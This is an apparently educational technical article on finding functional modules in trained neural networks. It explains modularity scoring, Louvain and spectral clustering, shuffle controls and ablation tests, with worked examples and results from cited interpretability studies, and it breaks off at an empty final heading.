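# Automatic detection and description of functional modules in trained neural network policies

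## What a functional module is and how one could be found automatically

A policy network is a neural network that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. Engineers train such networks for games, robots and control problems by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training makes the ones that earned reward more likely. The result is a large set of numbers, with no labels to show which part of the network steers, which part avoids collisions, or whether the network has such parts at all.

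Reading a policy one neuron at a time becomes unworkable as the network grows. An alternative is to look for functional modules, which are groups of neurons or weights that each perform an identifiable part of the network's task somewhat independently of the rest. Researchers hope an algorithm can find these groups and determine what each one does without a person inspecting the network first.

### A small policy network

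In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained policies small enough to draw on a page. In one task, the agent lives on a 4×4 grid with a goal and three moving obstacles. At every step the network receives an observation of eight numbers, which are the two coordinates of the goal and of each obstacle relative to the agent. These numbers pass through two hidden layers of 32 neurons each to four outputs, one for each possible move.

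Every hidden neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The four outputs are action scores, and the higher the score of a move, the more likely the agent is to make it. The agent then moves, the obstacles move, and a new observation comes in. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, collides or has taken 100 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so the average return here is the success rate.

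When the goal is two columns to the right and the path is clear, a trained network gives "right" the highest score. The cause is somewhere in its 8 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,408 weights. Which of these weights matter, and do the same ones matter when the goal is above?

### Why single neurons explain little

A patient reader could examine 64 hidden neurons one by one, but six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, contain 86,016 of the neurons studied in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

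Another difficulty is that a neuron may not represent any single thing. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and for the grid agent it might be "goal to the right" or "obstacle directly above". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that polysemantic neurons are unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

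In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks with synthetic data. One network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions causes interference. In an exact pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature also registers on each neighbour at cos 72°, or about 0.31 of its strength. This error does little harm when features seldom occur together, and a non-linear function can filter some of it out. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the result extends to real networks.

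Whether the neuron is the right unit of analysis is still an open question. Shilov and colleagues cite several papers from 2026 that defend it, including one by Arora and colleagues, who explained subject–verb agreement in language models with sets of neurons about as small and as accurate as sets of learned features. But these papers defend neurons as building blocks. Even a neuron with a clear meaning acts together with other neurons, and a choice between left and right depends on many of them at once.

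### Two kinds of module, and four steps to find one

A structural module is a group of neurons more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network, so anyone with the weights can look for one without running the network. A functional module is defined by what it does. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, list criteria for its independence that go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor: the module performs only a sub-function of the whole, responds only to certain kinds of input, keeps working when another module is damaged, and has limited access to information outside itself. A module can meet each criterion partially.

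No algorithm can search for function directly, so methods search for a measurable property that should accompany it, then test whether it did. Most methods first choose the units, then measure how related each pair is, group the related units, and finally test and describe the groups. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) follows these steps for image classifiers. The table compares its choices with those made for grid-world policies and for a language model.

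| Step | Hod and colleagues: image classifiers | Soligo and colleagues: grid-world policies | Shilov and colleagues: a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the units | Neurons, or whole channels in convolutional networks | Neurons | Neurons |
| Measure relatedness | Size of the connecting weights, or correlation of activations | Size of the connecting weights, compared with correlation of activations | How often both neurons matter to the same prediction |
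| Group | Spectral clustering, with the number of groups fixed beforehand | An extended Louvain algorithm | The Leiden algorithm, a relative of Louvain |
| Test and describe | Disable the group; generate images that excite it | Overwrite the group's weights and count the agent's moves | Disable the group, then everything around it |

Each choice loses some information. A measure based on the size of a weight treats excitatory and inhibitory connections alike, as Hod and colleagues acknowledge. Most grouping algorithms return a partition, which assigns every neuron to exactly one group, but superposition gives reason to expect that some neurons belong to several. Testing can reject a bad group but cannot recover a good one that the grouping step split.

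### Scoring a partition, and improving it

Grouping usually relies on community detection, a family of algorithms that split a graph into densely connected groups of nodes. Here the nodes are neurons and the links carry the measured relatedness. To compare one partition with another, the algorithms need a score, and the most common is the modularity score Q. It measures how far the connection weight inside groups exceeds what random wiring with the same node strengths would give:

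$$Q = \sum_{C}\left[\frac{W_C}{m} - \left(\frac{K_C}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the groups. $W_C$ is the total weight of the links inside group $C$, and $m$ is the total weight of all links in the graph, so the first term is the share of the weight that lies inside the group. A neuron's strength is the total weight of its links, and $K_C$ is the sum of the strengths of the neurons in $C$. The squared term is the average share that would fall inside the group if the neurons were wired at random.

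In a small example, two chains of three neurons, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3, have links of weight 1, and a cross-link of weight 0.2 joins A1 to B2. The links inside the chains carry 4 of the total weight of 4.2, a share of 0.952. Each chain has half of the total node strength, so random wiring would put a quarter of the weight inside each chain, for a combined share of 0.5. Splitting the graph into the two chains therefore gives a modularity Q of 0.952 − 0.5, or about 0.45. If the cross-link's weight rises to 1, the share inside the chains drops to 0.8 and Q drops to 0.30.

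With six neurons one can try every partition. With thousands one cannot, and Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed a shortcut now known as the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in a group of its own and visits the nodes in turn. Moving a lone node $i$ into a group $C$ changes the score by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{k_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{k_i K_C}{2m^2}$$

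where $k_i$ is the strength of node $i$, $k_{i,C}$ is the weight of the links from $i$ to $C$, and $K_C$ is again the summed strength of the nodes in $C$. The node goes wherever the gain is largest, and stays put if no move helps.

In the example with the weak cross-link, suppose the algorithm starts with A1. Joining A2 would raise Q by 0.17 and joining B2 would lower it by 0.03, so A1 joins A2. The algorithm then considers A2, which has a link of weight 1 to both A1 and A3. Grouping A2 with A3 gives a slightly larger gain (0.18) than grouping it with A1, because A3 has no cross-link and so a slightly lower strength. A2 therefore moves to A3's group, and in the next round A1 joins them, for a gain of 0.14. The B neurons are grouped in the same way. Once no single move raises Q, the algorithm merges each group into one node, adds up the links between groups and starts again on the smaller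 graph. Here it stops, because merging the two chains would put everything into one group, and Q is always 0 for a single group.

The algorithm is fast, but its answer can depend on the order in which it visits nodes, and it has the same faults as the score it maximises. A 2023 retrospective by Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, describes two of these faults. Maximising Q finds communities even in random graphs, and it favours groups of a certain size whether or not the graph has them. The 2008 paper shows the second fault in a ring of 30 fully connected clusters of five nodes, each joined to the next by one link. The obvious partition into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring clusters into pairs scores 0.888, so maximising Q favours the pairs. The score's random baseline also assumes that any two nodes can connect,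 which is false of a layered network, so this fault matters for policies in particular.

### Dense wiring without a separate function

A high Q does not establish that a network's modules have separate functions. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and an adjustable share of the possible links between them. Each half received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to report the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each half could recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit indicating whether it was odd or even.

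Q cannot exceed 0.5 for two equal groups. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the possible cross-links present, the halves showed little or no specialisation on their own digits. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by retraining a small readout on each half, locating the weights most useful for each digit, and checking how steady a half's activity stayed when only the other digit changed. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible cross-links remained. Their 2025 experiments, with smaller halves and partly different measures, again found only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4. The two chains in the worked example score 0.45.

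These were toy networks for recognising digits, not policies, but they suffice as a counterexample. The explanation is probably that Q measures the amount of connection, not what passes through it. Even 18% of 10,000 possible links is about 1,800 links in each direction, when one bit would have been enough. Functional specialisation can also develop before structural specialisation, as *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports for recurrent networks trained to keep two groups of neurons informationally distinct.

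### Testing a group, and what would count as success

Evidence about a group's function has to come from its effect on the output. The basic tool is ablation, which means disabling part of a network, for example by setting activations to zero, to see what changes. A group is necessary if removing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping it while removing the rest of a stated region, such as the other neurons in the same layers, preserves the output. Sufficiency means little if the region doesn't affect the output, so Shilov and colleagues also require that removing the whole region changes the output. A group can be necessary even if no single member is, because the remaining members may compensate when one is removed.

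Ablating every neuron for every input is slow. Attribution, an estimate of how much a neuron or weight contributed to a particular output, is a faster first pass. A common version multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the log-probability of "right" rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the estimated contribution is 0.6. This assumes that the rate stays constant as the activation falls to zero. In a non-linear network it may not, so attribution is better for finding candidates than for confirming them.

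A method for finding functional modules succeeds if its groups of neurons recur across training runs, outperform random groups of equal size, and predict behaviour under intervention. A group recurs if each run contains a group with the same role, such as vertical movement, whichever neurons compose it. Recurrence is defined by role because neuron numbers do not correspond between runs that start from different random weights.

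Detected groups are compared with random ones because disabling many neurons tends to do damage whichever ones they are. Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so a group with nothing special about it would come out ahead of all 19 about one time in twenty. In their image classifiers, the detected groups were important to performance disproportionately often, but not always more important on average. In the language model that Shilov and colleagues examined, small groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups.

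Prediction is the hardest of these requirements, and the one that justifies calling a module functional. Labeling a group "vertical movement" implies that, with the group disabled, the agent will rarely move up or down but will still choose sensibly between left and right. If the agent instead moves badly in every direction, the group mattered but the label was wrong. The prediction has to be made before the group is disabled, and it should be tested on episodes that were not used to choose the label.

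## Grouping neurons by their connection weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) looked for structural modules in trained networks using spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups with only weak links between them. Almost all of their networks were image classifiers, and they left open whether the findings hold in other domains, including policies.

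### Turning the network into a graph

Each neuron, including the input pixels and the output scores, becomes a node in a graph. Two neurons in adjacent layers share a link if a non-zero weight connects them, and the strength of the link is the absolute value of that weight. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, do not appear in the graph.

Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, and the responses of one filter at every position form a channel. Filan and colleagues treat each channel as a node and weight the link between two channels by the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that connect them. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

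### The normalised cut

Spectral clustering aims for a partition with a low normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

$X_1$ to $X_k$ are the groups, and $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the links leaving group $X_i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the summed strength of the group's neurons, the same quantity as $K_C$ in the modularity score. The n-cut is lower when the groups are better separated.

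Filan and colleagues relate the n-cut to a probability. Each link has two ends, one at each neuron it connects. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of the link ends at its neurons with probability proportional to the link's weight, the probability that the link leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by $k$. This probability, the leaving share, is easier to interpret than the n-cut.

In the earlier example, a link of weight 0.2 joined the chains A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3. Each chain has a volume of 4.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/4.2 + 0.2/4.2, or 0.095, and the leaving share is just under 5%. Dividing by volume keeps the algorithm from cutting off single neurons. If the cross-link had a weight of 1, separating the chains would cut a weight of 1, and so would separating A3 from everything else. The n-cut would be 0.4 for the two chains and 1.11 for A3 against the rest, so the chains would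 be the better partition.

### From eigenvectors to groups

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem first. It gives each neuron $i$ a number $u_i$ instead of a group, and chooses the numbers so that strongly linked neurons get similar ones. This amounts to making the following ratio small:

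$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i\,u_i^2}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the strength of neuron $i$. Giving every neuron the same number makes $\lambda$ zero but separates nothing. The next solution therefore has to balance: its numbers, weighted by strength, must sum to zero, so some are positive and some negative. Each later solution has to be independent of the earlier ones in the same sense. The solutions are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, $D^{-1}(D-A)$, where $A$ holds the link weights and $D$ has the strengths on its diagonal. The values of $\lambda$ are its eigenvalues.

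For the two chains with the weak cross-link, the second eigenvector assigns 1.00 to A3, 0.92 to A2 and 0.68 to A1. It assigns −0.83 to B2 and −0.91 to both B1 and B3. A1 and B2 are closest to zero because the cross-link pulls them together, but the gap between the chains is still obvious.

To form $k$ groups, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which give every neuron $k$ coordinates. K-means then places $k$ centres among the neurons, assigns each neuron to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In the example, it returns the two chains. The result may not be the best partition, and it can depend on where the centres start. Finding the eigenvectors also takes a lot of computation when networks are large.

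This method requires choosing the number of groups, $k$, in advance. Filan and colleagues used 12, for no reason specific to the networks. An alternative is to estimate $k$ by counting the eigenvalues near 0, since each well-separated group contributes one. In the two-chain example the eigenvalues begin 0, 0.083, 1, and the jump after the second suggests two groups.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) applied this rule to small regression networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output depended on a single input, so the task consisted of four unrelated parts. When training added noise that grew with a neuron's activity, the jump came after the fourth eigenvalue, as it should. Without noise, the networks found solutions that mixed the four parts, so training on a separable task does not guarantee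 modular connections.

For recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead tries every number of groups $k$ from 2 to 10 and keeps the partition with the best score. The score preserves the signs of the weights, which Filan and colleagues discard. It equals how far the positive weight inside groups exceeds chance, minus how far the negative weight does. The score therefore counts inhibition against a group, which is debatable because neurons that suppress one another may belong to one mechanism, such as one that chooses between left and right.

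### Comparing trained networks with their own shuffles

A low n-cut is weak evidence of modularity by itself, because deleting most of a network's weights lowers it even if the remaining weights have no particular arrangement. The control is to shuffle the weights within each layer, so that the same weights connect different neurons, and to cluster the shuffled network in the same way. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than the shuffled one, the arrangement of its weights, and not just their sizes, must explain its low n-cut.

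The approach goes back to *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper superseded. Its networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and classified small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale). After training, pruning removed 90% of the weights. The algorithm then divided the neurons of each network, and of 320 shuffled copies of it, into four groups.

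All ten Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, as did about two thirds of the MNIST networks but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. These networks also classified badly, with a test accuracy of about 42%, but poor learning can't be the whole explanation. Ten more CIFAR-10 networks trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, were no more accurate, yet nine of them had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles.

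Even the positive results were modest. The Fashion-MNIST networks without dropout had an average n-cut of 1.88, compared with 1.99 for their shuffled versions, so on average 47% of the link weight in a group led out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled networks.

For the 2021 paper, Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffles, and tried more kinds of network. They also varied the training, sometimes adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squared size (L2). The table counts each network twice, once before pruning and once after. VGG is a family of larger convolutional networks.

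| Networks | Training | Lower n-cut than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | No weight penalty, with or without dropout | 40 of 40 |
| | L1 penalty | 0 of 20 |
| | L2 penalty | 7 of 20 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | L2 penalty, before pruning | 10 of 10 |
| | All other settings | 3 of 70 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, after pruning, with or without L2 penalty | 9 of 10 |
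| | All other settings | 1 of 40 |

The results depend so heavily on architecture and training that nobody could predict from them whether a new kind of network, such as a policy, would be clusterable. Six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, did better. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though the difference could be tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, against 4.185 for its shuffles.

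Some of the failures may come from the measure itself. With an L2 penalty, a few fully connected networks had an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues judged these values misleading and retrained the networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. Small groups probably also became disconnected in the shuffles of networks with an L1 penalty. After pruning on MNIST, these shuffles had an average n-cut of 2.72, compared with 10.06 for the trained networks. The number of groups also matters. The fully connected networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, but with two groups, none of 40 pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles.

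Clusterability seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained 20 networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which were too many to memorise, and none of the networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled versions. With only 3,000 such images, the ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. This is evidence against interpreting the clusters as functional modules, because random labels have no sub-tasks for a module to perform.

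Other experiments used tasks with obvious parts. In one, two digits stood side by side and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum, so a network could process each half separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks averaged an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the answer was that digit, the networks averaged 8.92, against 9.04 for their shuffles. This is consistent with separate processing producing separate clusters. In the Fashion-MNIST version, the networks given two different images again had the wider gap to their shuffles, but their n-cut was higher than that of the networks whose halves matched. When networks had to classify digits and also count vertical lines in other images, their n-cuts fell between those of networks trained on either task alone. If each kind of image had its own region of the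 network, the n-cut should have been lower than both.

### Different graphs for the same behaviour

A more basic problem is that two networks can behave identically and still have different graphs. Many networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Multiplying its input by a positive number $c$ therefore multiplies its output by $c$. If a neuron's incoming weights and bias grow by a factor of $c$ and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, the two changes cancel:

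$$\frac{w_{\text{out}}}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c\,(w_{\text{in}}x+b)\big)=w_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{\text{in}}x+b)$$

The two chains can serve as a tiny network, with A1 and B1 as inputs, A2 and B2 as hidden ReLU neurons, and A3 and B3 as outputs. Rescaling A2 with $c$ = 0.1 reduces the weight of A1–A2 from 1 to 0.1 and raises that of A2–A3 from 1 to 10, without changing the outputs for any input. However, A1's strongest link in the graph is now the cross-link to B2, which has a weight of 0.2. The best division into two groups now puts A1 with the B neurons, and the n-cut drops from 0.095 to 0.027, which makes the network look more modular.

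Filan and colleagues point out this problem and correct for it in one case. They trained some networks with an added penalty for low clusterability, which would push training towards rescalings that don't change what the network computes. So after every training step they rescaled each hidden neuron to give the vector of its incoming weights and bias a length of √2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. With the penalty, seven of ten pruned networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, compared with four of ten without it, while test accuracy fell from 93% to 90%.

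They describe the correction only for this kind of training. For all other networks, the graph uses the trained weights unchanged, apart from an adjustment for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations. Hod and colleagues' graphs have the same weakness. The shuffling control doesn't remove it, because shuffling spreads the large and small weights of a rescaled neuron across the whole layer. Nothing in ordinary training favours extreme rescalings, so the effect may be small in practice. Repeating the clustering after normalising the weights would show whether it is.

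Qian and colleagues normalise each neuron's incoming weight vector to unit length before clustering. This removes the effect of rescaling that neuron, but not the effect of rescaling neurons in the previous layer, because their outgoing weights are among the weights being compared.

### Testing whether the clusters have functions

These clusters are defined only by network structure. Hod and colleagues, some of whom led the clusterability paper, tested whether the clusters also have a function, again in image classifiers. They used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. Because neurons at different depths tend to represent different things, the researchers split every cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

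Besides graphs of weights, they also built graphs of activity, in which the strength of the link between two neurons is the squared rank correlation of their inputs to the ReLU across a set of images. Rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, even if the relation is not linear. For each type of graph, they clustered either the whole network at once or each layer together with its neighbouring layers.

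They call a cluster important if accuracy falls when they lesion it, a form of ablation that sets all weights into and out of its neurons to zero. They call a cluster coherent if its neurons respond to related features. To measure coherence, they used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts the pixels of an image to excite the chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite the whole cluster, its neurons probably respond to related features.

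To combine the comparisons for one network, they ranked each cluster among its 19 controls. The best of the 20 ranks becomes the percentile 0.025, the next 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. The Fisher statistic is the average of the negative logarithms:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the percentile of cluster $i$ and $n$ is the number of clusters. If the clusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would be about 0.98. A first place contributes 3.69 and a last place only 0.03, so a few outstanding clusters can raise the statistic even when many others do badly.

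The effect measure describes the typical cluster by averaging $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all clusters, where $x$ is a cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random controls. A value of 1 means no difference from the controls, and no single cluster's value can exceed 2.

The two numbers can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that disabling any of four clusters out of ten does twice as much damage as disabling its controls, while disabling any of the other six does a tenth as much, and that the four rank first and the six rank last. The Fisher statistic is 1.49, far above 0.98, but the average damage is 0.86 times that of random groups and the effect measure is 0.64. This network has some unusually important clusters even though its average cluster is less important than a random group. This can happen when the partition gathers critical neurons into a few clusters and fills the others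 with neurons the network can do without.

The invented figures are close to the real ones for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives Hod and colleagues' results for clusters found from the whole network's weights.

| Network and data | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect | Visualisation score: Fisher statistic | Visualisation score: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
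| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | not tested | not tested |

Every network tested for importance had more highly important clusters than chance would produce, but in three of the five the average effect was below 1. The method is therefore useful for finding some groups that deserve a closer look, but the fact that it returned a cluster does not make that cluster likely to be a functional module.

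The clusters did not correspond to the classes the networks had to recognise. If a cluster handled one class, disabling it should reduce accuracy on that class much more than on the others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit class, and found that in all five networks the typical cluster had a smaller gap than random groups did. Some clusters in VGG networks on CIFAR-10 had unusually large gaps, though. Most clusters seem to handle features of the image rather than the final answer. If the same held in a policy, disabling a cluster might disturb what the agent detects without removing any one action.

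Clustering neurons by activity did not find important clusters more reliably than clustering them by weights, although weights contain no information about how the network behaves on real images. The results for coherence were more mixed. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, clustering the whole network by activity gave a Fisher statistic of 2.34 and an effect of 1.33, compared with 1.46 and 0.87 for weights. Part of that advantage may come from the method itself, because neurons grouped for varying together should be easier to excite with a single image, and both measures ignore whether the neurons' activity rises or falls.

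A group of near-copies of one neuron could also look coherent, and perhaps important, without being much of a module. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, because such networks should contain less redundancy. For clusters found from the whole network's weights, the importance effect rose from 0.68 to 1.03, so redundancy probably doesn't fully explain it. Their evidence on coherence is less reliable. The appendix gives identical figures for the unregularised networks in the lesion and visualisation tests, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

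Hod and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests identifies the sub-task a cluster performs or how clusters work together. They come closest with a network trained to add two digits shown side by side. They drew the pixels that each first-layer cluster correlated with, and the pictures showed that almost every cluster responded to one half of the image. Random groups showed this much less clearly. The experimenters already knew the parts of this task and could recognise them in the pictures. With an unfamiliar policy, someone would still have to work out what each cluster was for.

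### How much separation specialisation takes

Working backwards from a trained network cannot show how much structural separation a function needs. Béna and Goodman therefore set the separation themselves in the two-part digit networks described earlier. Each part has $n$ neurons with all $n^2$ internal connections, and a fraction $p$ of the possible connections runs across in each direction. The share of connections inside the parts is then $1/(1+p)$. Random wiring would put half of them there, so

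$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

In the latest version of the study, published in January 2025, Béna and Goodman used parts of 25 neurons each. They still found only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4. A score of 0.4 corresponds to about 69 connections in each direction between parts of this size.

The leaving share allows a rough comparison with trained classifiers. It is 10% at Q = 0.4 and 1% at Q = 0.49. The Fashion-MNIST networks of 2020 had a leaving share of 47% with four groups, and the pruned MNIST networks of 2021, trained without dropout or a penalty, had 74% with twelve groups. These figures are not strictly comparable, because more groups always leave more weight outside, and because Béna and Goodman counted connections while Filan and colleagues summed their weights, but the gap is wide. If some clusters in image classifiers have functions,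 isolation is unlikely to be the reason. The algorithm may group neurons that serve a common purpose but are still strongly connected to the rest of the network.

Specialisation also depends on conditions other than separation. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were the same. The more often they matched, the less the parts specialised, because either digit was then a good predictor of the other. Scarce resources increased specialisation. When each part saw only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the parts, and fewer connections meant more specialisation. When both parts saw both digits, it depended mainly on the size of the parts, which specialised once each was too small to recognise both digits alone.

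The parts also specialised more when they fed a shared output layer than when each had its own and the more confident one determined the answer. In the second design, one part often made all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a kind of specialisation, but their measures count it as a lack of specialisation because they test whether each part handles its own digit, and the deciding part needs information about both.

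In the same recurrent networks, specialisation changed while the network was processing a single input. When many connections joined the parts, each part became less specialised on its own digit as soon as the parts began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, a part whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise on the other digit, then moved back towards its own when it appeared. The weights are the same at every step, so a partition computed from them cannot show when a group has a function of its own.

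## Grouping neurons by what they respond to and what they affect

Activations can show which neurons are active together, as in Hod and colleagues' activity graphs. Two neurons are similar upstream if they respond to inputs in similar ways. They are similar downstream if changing them affects the output in similar ways, even if they respond to different inputs. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared the groups that these two kinds of similarity produce in small image classifiers.

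### Upstream and downstream similarity

One upstream measure is the absolute covariance of two neurons' activations:

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{n-1}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(h_i(x_t)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_t)-\bar h_j\big)\right|$$

Here $h_i(x_t)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x_t$, and $\bar h_i$ is its average over all $n$ inputs. The value is large if the two neurons' activations rise and fall together, or if one consistently rises when the other falls.

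One downstream measure compares the neurons' effects on the outputs:

$$S^{\text{down}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{n}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

The derivative $\partial y_o/\partial h_i$ is the rate at which output $y_o$ changes with the activation of neuron $i$ at input $x_t$. The value comparing two neurons is large if small changes in their activations move the same outputs.

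The measures can disagree, as in this invented grid policy with four hidden neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 have an activation of 1 when the goal is up and to the right, and neurons 3 and 4 do when an obstacle is near. All activations are otherwise 0. Neuron 1 raises the score of "right" by 1 and neuron 3 lowers it by 1, while neuron 2 raises the score of "up" by 1 and neuron 4 lowers it by 1. Over four inputs that cover each combination of goal and obstacle once, the covariance is 1/3 for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 and 0 for all other pairs. The downstream measure is 1 for pairs 1–3 and 2–4 and 0 for all others.

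The upstream groups are therefore the goal neurons and the obstacle neurons, and the downstream groups are the "right" neurons and the "up" neurons. Each partition has a modularity Q of 0.5 on its own graph, so Q can't be used to choose between them. Taking the absolute value also puts neurons 1 and 3 in the same group, even though one raises the score of "right" and the other lowers it.

Lange and colleagues used two further measures. The upstream measure compares how two neurons react to small changes in the pixels. The downstream measure is how much one neuron's effect on the loss, the error that training minimises, depends on the other neuron's activation. They applied each of the four measures with and without a normalisation that keeps highly variable neurons from dominating, for eight versions in total.

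They trained 270 networks to recognise MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and discarded 21 whose accuracy was below 80%. The networks differed in the strength of an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or dropout. For each hidden layer and each measure, an algorithm searched for the partition with the highest Q. The algorithm also set the number of groups, which rarely exceeded six.

Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, so they concluded that the neurons within each group had become near-copies of one another. Copies are useful under dropout because one can supply the information when training switches off another. They suggest that the same redundancy may explain why dropout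 made the weights of Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. A higher Q in these networks therefore indicates more duplication and is weak evidence of how the network divides its work.

To compare partitions, they used a similarity score that is near 0 when two partitions are unrelated and near 1 when one predicts the other. Measures from the same family usually produced similar groups, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. However, with weak regularisation, even the upstream measures produced dissimilar groups. With a strong L1 penalty, the upstream groups were moderately similar to those from the unnormalised downstream measures.

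A comparison with 500 untrained networks showed that the upstream measures came to agree with each other only through training, whereas much of the agreement between downstream measures was already present in the untrained networks. When two downstream measures return the same groups, this is therefore weak evidence that training created those groups. Training only slightly narrowed the gap between the upstream and downstream measures.

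A network therefore does not have one set of modules that every good method should find. Learning which neurons of a policy track obstacles requires an upstream measure. A label such as "vertical movement" is a claim about outputs, so a downstream measure is better suited to finding the neurons behind it. How often the two measures would disagree in a real policy is unknown. Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may not even have a meaningful modular solution. Upstream and downstream groups might align more closely in a policy whose task has separate parts.

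### Sorting neurons and texts together

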